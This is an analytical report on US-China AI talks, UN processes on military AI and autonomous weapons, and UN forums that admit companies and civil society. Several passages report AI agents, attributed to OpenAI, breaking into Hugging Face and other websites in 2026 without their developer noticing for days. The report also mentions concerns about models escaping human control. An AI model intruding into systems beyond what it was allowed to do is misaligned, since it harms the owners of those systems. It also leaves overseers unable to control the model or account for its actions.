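| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers |
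| Venice, September 2024 | Each state should have an authority that detects and responds to AI incidents, and an international body should link these authorities |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a model is safe before they release it, and states should agree on red lines that others can verify |

Most of the signatories are academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, signed the statements from Beijing and Shanghai. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI took part in the Beijing meeting.

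There is some evidence that officials paid attention. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had attended the Beijing meeting, which it interpreted as tacit approval. The Venice proposal raised a problem that the two governments took up two years later. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed it, asked in the New York Times whom anyone would call if a model began to improve itself. However, neither government is known to have credited the group with influencing its policy, and the Chinese officials may have attended only to learn what their own scientists were saying.

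### Unofficial talks on military AI

The best-known series of unofficial talks on military AI began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Its first leaders knew their governments well but no longer had to speak for them. John Allen, a retired American general, was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying was a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

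In December 2020 Allen and Fu published a pair of essays in the magazine *Noema*. The essays described discussions about how people should supervise AI weapons and which targets those weapons should never attack, such as the networks that control nuclear weapons. In 2024 the two institutions published a joint glossary of AI terms. UNIDIR has made slow progress on a lexicon for many more countries, which suggests that this kind of work may be easier for a group from only two.

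The dialogue continued after Allen left Brookings in 2022. Two institutions with their own staff were responsible for it, which probably made it less vulnerable to the loss of a leader than the 2023 Berkeley workshop, which an OpenAI team organised.

American AI developers have also talked to Chinese experts in private. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The governments reportedly knew about the meetings, but the public learned of them only months later, so any list of unofficial talks is likely to be incomplete.

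### How unofficial talks work and what limits them

Both sides have to trust the host. A mediator like the Shaikh Group has no AI products to sell, and Tsinghua can reach Chinese participants who might ignore an invitation from an American think tank. Most of the preparation happens in private. The hosts agree on topics and guests, circulate short papers, and decide whether to publish anything. A Chinese professor who first saw a sentence about Taiwan in a draft statement on the last afternoon would probably have to refuse to sign it.

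Participants often ask officials beforehand which questions would be useful, and brief them afterwards, normally in confidence.

Travel difficulties limit these talks. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's armed forces. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Meetings in England, Italy or Switzerland avoid the American visa problem, though Chinese participants may still need their employer's permission.

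Export controls restrict what people can share once they have arrived. In 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to host the Beijing dialogue, to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods or technical data to listed organisations. An engineer from OpenAI could still discuss a published paper with a scientist from the academy, but would have to consult a lawyer before explaining an unpublished method for testing a model.

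Some participants also take a personal risk. A Chinese scientist who criticises his government's policy abroad may face trouble at home. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted several academics in the United States over undisclosed links with China as part of its China Initiative, and a number of the cases collapsed. American scientists of Chinese origin therefore have reason to be careful about meeting Chinese officials. Such worries tend to push discussion towards dangers that neither government objects to discussing, such as a model escaping human control, and away from how either country's military uses AI.

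### One round in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation.

China's account, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed in *Радио Китай*, describes the exchange as thorough, professional and constructive. According to this account, the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. China wanted to discuss its right to develop the technology as well as the dangerous uses that the United States wanted to discuss.

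In August 2024 the two governments said they would hold a second round at a suitable time, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government has fully explained why. The American election and the dispute over chips probably both contributed, and since the two sides had set no date, neither had to announce a cancellation. The American officials who had prepared the first round lost their posts when the administration changed.

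Diplomacy outside this channel did produce one result in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The agreement of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first exchange took place in September, during trade consultations before another summit in Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The chairs were Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade talks with the United States, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

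China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although their diplomats had met in Geneva two years earlier. The ministry may have meant the first under the new arrangement. On both sides, economic officials had taken over the talks from diplomats and security officials. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would next meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

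After the Washington summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China announced much the same. Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November. Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

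On 10 November, Bessent gave a fuller account in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that organises its own unofficial talks. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Bessent as saying that the governments were still setting up the alert channel. There was therefore no sign that the channel was working seven weeks after the leaders had agreed to it.

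### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not launch major military action without a person's involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Lima commitment was in writing, and no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the new one, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its summary of the meeting, China promised in general terms to cooperate more on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

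The promised round of the dialogue was probably separate from the leaders' meeting. Before the leaders met, United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the round for 27 November and were still deciding the agenda and participants. No other outlet is known to have confirmed that date. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next exchange as due that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*.

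It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place on 27 November. Neither government is known to have published a list of participants or a result. The governments may have met privately or postponed the dialogue. Another Trump-Xi meeting, in Miami in December, could have given them a reason to wait. The two armed forces have been more open about their own talks. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

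There is also no sign that companies or scientists have a formal role. The head of the American chip company Nvidia was at the Beijing and Washington summits, but this does not show that he took part in the AI talks. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so its head would know less than they do about how their models fail. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments would find that hard to do well without consulting any developers.

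### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company, and its engineers find signs that the agent runs on an American model. Before Beijing can use the new channel, an official has to decide whether this counts as an incident, find out whom to call and choose what evidence to hand over. Neither government has published an answer to any of these questions.

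One obstacle is that the two governments use different terms for the technology. The White House calls AI "super intelligence" and describes a channel for incidents involving it, while the Chinese foreign ministry's statement refers only to AI. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for future systems that far exceed human abilities. Both governments presumably mean to cover today's models, but a written definition would remove the doubt. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The police might handle a stolen model, but a market crash might require a call to the central bank within minutes.

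It is just as unclear which offices would be responsible. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent and He lead the talks, but a finance ministry would be an unusual office to handle urgent calls about an attack on a power grid. The defence officials who met in Washington already deal with crisis communication, so they would be a natural choice for a military incident, but less so for a failure in a company's laboratory.

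China seems to see the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed points for the November talks in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account there had been too little time in September for these details.

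Even a precise agreement would depend on information from the companies. OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not discover this until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Beijing had called on 14 July, American officials could not have said whose agents were responsible. They would have needed to reach the right people at OpenAI, who did not yet know either. Until OpenAI found out, the officials could have said only that the US government had not ordered the attack, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe them.

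Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. The best reason to pair the channel with a regular dialogue is that an official who has met her counterpart several times has some basis for judging a denial.

### Why the leaders agreed to talk

The July attack and later intrusions made the problem look urgent. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

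Trump and Xi agreed to AI talks in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so these incidents cannot explain the whole process. They are a better explanation for the alert channel, which Bessent concentrated on in his meetings before the September summit.

Trade explains much of the timing and the choice of negotiators. The September exchange was part of a round of trade consultations, and preparations for November continued within the same framework. The leaders also had four summits planned for 2026, which gave their officials deadlines and a reason to find something to announce. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead also makes him freer to approve the discussions.

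Because the AI dialogue depends on trade talks, a tariff dispute that stops the trade consultations could stop it as well. On 6 November, Vice Premier He spoke to Bessent and the US Trade Representative by video. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports complaints about American trade restrictions but does not mention AI.

The unofficial talks probably influenced what the governments discussed more than when they met. Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing human control of weapons for years before the Lima statement, and the scientists in Venice had proposed a system for responding to incidents. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed leading participants in Track 2 talks for its article on the November agenda, which suggests that people close to the Chinese state consider these participants worth hearing. But human control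 and hotlines are obvious subjects, and officials could have thought of them on their own.

The slow progress on definitions counts against any strong claim about the influence of the unofficial talks. Specialists from the two countries had years to propose a definition of an AI incident, yet the governments announced a channel in September without defining one. Either the specialists never agreed on a definition or their work did not reach the negotiators. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at Brookings discussed practical ways to run the dialogue in October, in response to a decision the leaders had already made.

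### What a rival could gain

Critics worry that talks could help a rival catch up. If American officials explain how they test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, for example, Chinese engineers may learn which abilities American models have and how to measure their own. A government that is behind could also use a dialogue to gain time, by arguing that new restrictions would harm the talks. China's protest in Geneva showed that it connects AI safety with access to technology.

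According to Chow, former American officials answered the first worry in July 2026 by saying that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can learn about the United States in the same way, so this argument works only if each side learns something it could not easily find out alone. The argument is more convincing for an alert channel than for a detailed exchange of testing methods. A warning that an agent has escaped need not include the model's design, although the most useful warning would include what the agent can do.

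The talks have not yet stopped the United States from adding restrictions. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead.

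## The UN exchanges on military AI

The United States agreed in 2026 to talk to China about AI but would not discuss military AI at the UN. That June, other member states met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI, joined by researchers, companies and civil society groups. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices. Arranging it took two General Assembly resolutions and a long report. In a separate UN process, countries have met regularly for about a decade to discuss autonomous weapons, so that process better shows what a lasting mandate can achieve.

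### Two resolutions and a report

Any member state can propose a resolution to the General Assembly. Drafts on weapons go first to the First Committee, where all 193 members have a vote, and the full Assembly then votes again. Outsiders who want a resolution need a state to propose it.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, proposed a text on military AI in 2024. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. The text became resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, and to list the rules that others had already proposed.

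Requesting a report is an easy way to get a subject onto the UN's agenda because it commits governments to very little, so few have a reason to object. The report then gives the Assembly something to discuss the following year. The sponsors also left out autonomous weapons, which avoided a dispute with the forum that already dealt with them.

Organisations other than governments also sent the Secretary-General their views, which the United Nations printed after the states' replies, almost ninety pages into the report. The contributors included the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and AutoNorms, a European research project on autonomous weapons. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is listed under "civil society", although it was launched by the Dutch government, which also helped to request the report. This connection is public, but it makes the number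 of submissions a less reliable measure of civil society's interest.

The two sponsors proposed a second draft resolution in 2025. According to a United Nations transcript of the First Committee, they had consulted governments individually, in smaller groups and in open consultations, and had also held talks with a core group of states from several regions. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58.

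The new resolution called a three-day meeting in 2026 "for States to further share perspectives", as UNODA quotes it, on the Secretary-General's report, existing proposals for rules and next steps. UNODA had to organise these "informal exchanges", as the Assembly called them, and write a factual summary for the First Committee. Participants did not have to negotiate a text. Companies and civil society groups could attend, but the resolution's wording made it a meeting for states.

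The votes show that support for a text depends heavily on what its sponsors ask for. Most of these figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Text | What it did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | Asked for views and a report | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | Called the Geneva exchanges | 167 | 5 | 5 |
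| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2025 | Urged states to finish the elements of an agreement | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, December 2025 | Demanded human control | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The nuclear text won 49 fewer votes than resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted on the same day. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against the nuclear text. Yet Biden and Xi had affirmed much the same principle of human control in Lima a year earlier. The United States therefore probably objected less to human control than to the General Assembly demanding it, though its administration had also changed since Lima.

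### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Experts from governments and universities described how armed forces already use AI, including the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during airstrikes earlier that year. The United States did not attend, so nobody could ask its officials how carefully people had checked the system's suggestions. Palantir, the company behind Maven, demonstrated its software at UNIDIR's conference in Geneva that week, but a supplier may not know how officers used its product under pressure.

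Many diplomats and civil society participants worried that AI could shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. Officers would then have less time to notice a mistake, and a small clash could grow before either government understood what had happened. Some participants raised the same concern about nuclear command systems. Many speakers said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

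One session dealt with possible responses, ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Participants did not agree on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. They largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments spend the next few months considering what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

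Just Security confirms that researchers and companies from various countries took part. But neither Just Security nor Klare says how the organisers divided the time between states and other participants, or names any company that spoke. It is therefore hard to tell whether the researchers and companies shaped the discussion or mostly listened.

According to Just Security, the meeting was mainly about process. Most states wanted a new UN forum on military AI that every country could join. Many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Such a group meets over a fixed period to study a subject and report on it. Resolution 80/58 had provided for a single three-day meeting, whereas a working group could hold several sessions over a few years under the same chair, with dates known to governments in advance.

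Several states said that the group's mandate would need careful thought and should focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the responsible design of military systems. This is sensible, because a group told to discuss military AI in general could spend its first year on definitions. However, a government that wants no result can also use a debate about the mandate to delay the group's start.

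### The positions of the United States, Russia and China

The Biden administration supported the 2024 resolution, and the Trump administration opposed the one that followed. In explaining its opposition, the American delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The delegation also argued that it would violate national sovereignty for the UN to determine the future of AI.

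The Americans were objecting to what such a meeting might lead to, and most of the states in Geneva did go on to ask for something larger. The warning was out of proportion to the meeting itself, which lasted three days and had no power to make decisions.

The United States has taken the same position elsewhere. In 2026 it opposed an agenda item on new technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states discuss disarmament and agree recommendations by consensus. The commission could then meet only informally. The United States has also suspended its own international declaration on military AI, which had considerable support from friendly governments. According to PressAfrik, it said during the First Committee's debate in October 2026 that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain. It seems to prefer talks with its main competitor,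 where it can choose the subjects and leave at any time.

Russia voted against both resolutions on military AI but still attended the exchanges in Geneva. It said it would accept a UN dialogue that included everyone, involved all the major powers and worked by consensus. It suggested the Disarmament Commission as the venue, citing its universal membership and experience in drafting recommendations. The consensus rule would let Russia block any recommendation it disliked. Just Security suggests the proposal may have been mischievous, because the United States had just kept the commission from meeting formally.

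Russia does not insist on consensus for every text about AI, and appears to accept majority votes when it expects to win them. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft calls for wider access to the technology and opposes its monopolisation by a few companies and states, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Western governments voted against it, and a Russian diplomat accused them of trying to put off important decisions. Campaigners make the same accusation against Russia in the talks on autonomous weapons.

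China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. At the meeting, it accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. China has said it prefers the UN to summits like REAIM, and a UN forum would let it help write the rules. It also gives up little politically while the forum only hosts discussions. Just Security expects China to become more cautious if a process threatens to limit its own armed forces, and there is already some evidence of this. China publicly favours a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but in December 2025 it abstained on the resolution that urged states to finish the elements of one.

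A promise that nothing will pass without consensus might make the United States and Russia more willing to join a new forum, according to Just Security. It would probably work better with Russia, which has asked for consensus, than with the Trump administration, which objects to the UN discussing the subject at all. The other participants would give up the power to outvote Russia, with little assurance that the United States would join.

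### Autumn 2026 in New York

The sponsors had to decide whether to propose a working group at the First Committee's session in October. A conference in Geneva the following month was due to settle the future of the talks on autonomous weapons, and many states wanted to know its result before committing to another process. Delegates were already tired of overlapping UN meetings. But if the sponsors did not make the proposal in October, they would normally have to wait until the autumn of 2027.

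It is unclear what they did, since no outlet appears to have reported a First Committee vote in 2026 on a working group for military AI or on a second round of exchanges. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in December, so a decision could still come to light then. In the October debate, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control of weapons. Supporters of international rules looked ahead to the Nairobi summit in April 2027. The committee had not yet voted then, so their remarks do not show whether a UN meeting will also follow.

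The role of outsiders in any new forum is just as uncertain. Just Security lists it, along with the voting rule, among the questions states still have to settle. If states adopted a consensus rule and applied it to attendance, a single government could keep out a company or campaign group.

The committee did vote on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an agreement. Support had grown slightly since the previous year, when Stop Killer Robots reported that the committee had approved a resolution on the subject by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

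### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its parties first discussed the subject in informal meetings in 2014. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, which has met in most years since. Despite its name, the group is open to every state and to non-governmental bodies, so campaigners and the Red Cross can follow its work directly. Only the 128 states that belong to the convention take part in its decisions.

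The group works by consensus, so a single party's objection can block any text the chair proposes. If 127 governments want to negotiate a treaty and one does not, the chair has to find wording that the one government will tolerate, and that government has little reason to hurry. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes that any deal under this rule was likely to rest on a low common denominator.

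In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had produced, one of which confirms that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Since then the experts have worked on "elements" of a possible agreement, such as a description of the weapons it would cover. The 2025 dispute over what "selecting" a target means shows that even this description was still hard to agree on after years of meetings.

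Some states, frustrated with the pace, have taken the subject to the General Assembly, where one government cannot block a resolution. Bruun and colleagues record that discussions on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. Austria sponsors the Assembly's resolutions on the subject. In its December 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the convention's parties to finish their work, but did not go as far as creating a rival forum.

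### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties began their seventh review conference on 16 November 2026 and had to decide the future of the expert group. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties at least start negotiating one. Africanews reports that around 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

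Disputes over procedure took up much of the week. Russian objections to the rules forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats negotiated through the night and reached a compromise after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They never reviewed how well governments were applying the convention's existing rules, a main purpose of a review conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this very unfortunate given the number of wars under way.

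The compromise gives the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Both sides could accept the word "elaborate" because it lets governments that want a treaty treat the next two years as drafting, while those that don't can say they never agreed to negotiate.

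Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called it concrete because it should help states decide which autonomous weapons to ban and which to permit under rules. This view has some basis, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, whereas the previous one covered only the elements of an instrument.

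Campaigners were less impressed. Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Activists also say that armed drones that can attack on their own are already used in some wars. If they are right, the delay favours governments buying such weapons, because each purchase gives them more to lose from a ban.

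### Whether regular meetings lead to decisions

The autonomous weapons talks have most of what the Berkeley participants lacked: a mandate, UN staff, scheduled meetings and observers who have followed the subject for years. Even so, the clearest decision to come out of them in 2026 was to continue the talks. In this case at least, something other than a shortage of meetings prevented a binding agreement.

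The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. In 1995 the parties to the same convention agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people. Armies did not yet depend on those weapons, so no major power was determined to keep them. Several major powers do want to keep autonomous weapons, and the consensus rule allows any one of them to block a ban.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments that gave up on the convention agreed a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and another on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and they would probably also stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty that began in the General Assembly. Such a treaty could still affect how countries outside it behave, for example if suppliers in member countries stopped making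 components for the weapons. However, the landmine ban has weakened recently, as several members have announced plans to withdraw.

Regular meetings give diplomats time to compare definitions, consult their defence ministries and resolve objections to a draft one by one, which is hard to do at a summit every year or two. If a future American or Russian government changed its mind, it would find a text nearly ready to sign. But the meetings also make it easy for a reluctant government to answer its critics by saying that talks are continuing.

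An open-ended working group on military AI would probably follow a similar course. It could produce a list of confidence-building measures fairly quickly if they were voluntary, but would be much less likely to agree limits on how armed forces use AI, however often it met.

### AI executives at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind every UN member. Altman and Amodei spoke by invitation, and the Council's rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information.

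A developer had already addressed the Council in July 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its first meeting on AI, which Britain called. A UN transcript shows that South Korea chaired another meeting, of about three hours, on 24 September 2025. The presidency rotates monthly among members, and the president has considerable freedom to choose subjects and propose speakers. South Korea's two-year term on the Council ended three months after its meeting, so it could not chair another in 2026.

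An invitation to speak to the Council gives a company no continuing role. Altman and Amodei had no right to return if the Council later considered a response, and civil society groups had no right to question what they said. In Geneva, outsiders could attend for three days, but the delegates they spoke to could not decide anything.

The Council's members disagreed about what to do. At its meeting on AI that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and said that responsibility should not shift to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation. He also accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions.

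## UN forums that admit companies and civil society

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could address the Security Council in September 2026 because its members invited them. Three other UN forums have standing arrangements for companies and civil society groups to take part: the Internet Governance Forum, a cybersecurity body called the Global Mechanism, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly has decided that all three should keep meeting, so they don't need a new convener each year. The Assembly's members also decide who may attend and which subjects participants may raise, and they have used this power very differently in the three forums.

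### The Internet Governance Forum

The forum began as a compromise over who should run the internet. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that ended in Tunis in 2005, many governments wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee the internet address system. ICANN, an American non-profit, ran that system under a contract with the US government, and the US refused to give up its role. Governments settled for a forum that could discuss almost any internet issue but had no power to make decisions. It first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since.

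Anyone may register for the forum, and a minister, a Google employee and a campaigner can speak on the same panel. The UN Secretary-General appoints an advisory group of about 40 people from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. This group chooses the themes and picks sessions from outside proposals, so outsiders help to set the agenda, which is rare at the UN. Afnic, which manages France's internet domain, notes that the forum has no formal power to make decisions, but values it as a place where no participant can claim to be in charge.

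The forum's mandate had an end date for its first twenty years, and states extended it in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The mandate did not come with secure funding. A handful of staff in Geneva prepare the meetings, and donations from governments, companies and internet organisations pay for most of their work. The host country pays for the event. In 2013 the Indonesian organisers ran short of money and nearly had to cancel the meeting in Bali.

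In December 2025 the General Assembly reviewed how the World Summit's decisions had been carried out and made the forum permanent. CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape* reports that no state asked for a vote. The next high-level review is not due until 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

The forum's funding was less certain. heise online's *Internet Governance* reported during the review that the UN had not settled how much it would pay from its own budget. Germany offered one million euros. The forum probably needs a few million dollars a year, apart from what the host spends, so one donor can make a large difference. States can no longer end the forum by failing to renew it, but like UNIDIR's Centre it could shrink if donors lost interest.

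Governments also asked for a larger role in the forum as they made it permanent. Developing countries complained that governments and companies in richer countries were making decisions that affected everyone, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a British digital rights organisation. Late in the negotiations, states discussed creating a separate segment for governments. They settled on a dialogue among governments that everyone else may join, and left the details for later.

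The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025) is more critical of the change and describes it as part of a long, tense contest between states and non-state groups over the internet. The compromise still lets non-state groups take part, so "swallows" may be too strong. But UN rules already limited what participants could do at the IGF. At the 2009 meeting in Egypt, UN security staff removed a poster for a book on internet censorship that mentioned China's filtering system.

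### From a temporary working group to the Global Mechanism

States have discussed cybersecurity at the UN since Russia proposed a resolution on it in 1998. Small groups of government experts met from 2004, and two open-ended working groups followed from 2019. The second, which ran from 2021 to 2025, held 11 substantive sessions under the Singaporean diplomat Burhan Gafoor.

Gafoor listed its results in a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025). States had agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures and set up a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident. About 120 states had joined by October 2025. UN staff run simulation exercises and regularly test whether the contacts respond. As of late November 2026, China and the United States were not known to have reached this stage with their AI incident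 channel.

States had argued for years about what should follow the working group. France and its partners proposed a "programme of action" in 2020. Russia voted against a resolution on the proposal in 2023, and its delegate told the United Nations First Committee that Western countries wanted to replace the working group with a mechanism that suited them. In July 2025 states agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

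The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary meeting and sessions of two thematic groups in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. The review can change how the Mechanism works but will not decide whether it continues, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. At the first plenary, in New York in July 2026, states adopted agendas for that meeting and the 2027 plenary. A company's security team can therefore plan further ahead for this forum than for a REAIM summit.

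This certainty may reduce the pressure to agree. Members of the working group had to agree on a text before their mandate ran out, whereas members of the Mechanism can put off a disagreement until the following year. But according to EU Cyber Direct, the temporary group kept spending its time on what should succeed it. A permanent Mechanism ends that debate, though not the older one between states that want a binding treaty and states that want to apply the voluntary rules they already have.

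AI is becoming a larger part of these talks. UNIDIR's *GM summaries* report that many delegations in July described how AI helps attackers find weaknesses in software and write convincing fraudulent messages. One of the two thematic groups will examine new technological threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Some states do not want the Mechanism to repeat discussions of AI that take place elsewhere in the UN.

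### How one state can exclude an organisation

The July 2025 agreement includes the stakeholder modalities, the rules that determine which non-state bodies may attend and speak. UNODA publishes them.

1. An organisation applies to the secretariat during an annual window. One that already has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council only has to declare its interest. Others must describe their purpose and relevant work.
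2. States consider the applications. If none objects, accreditation lasts until the end of the five-year cycle.
3. A state that objects tells the chair. It may give a general reason but does not have to.
4. The chair passes on any reason to the other states and consults informally for up to three months.
5. The chair can then propose to admit the organisation, but only if there is consensus. In practice the state that objected has to give way.

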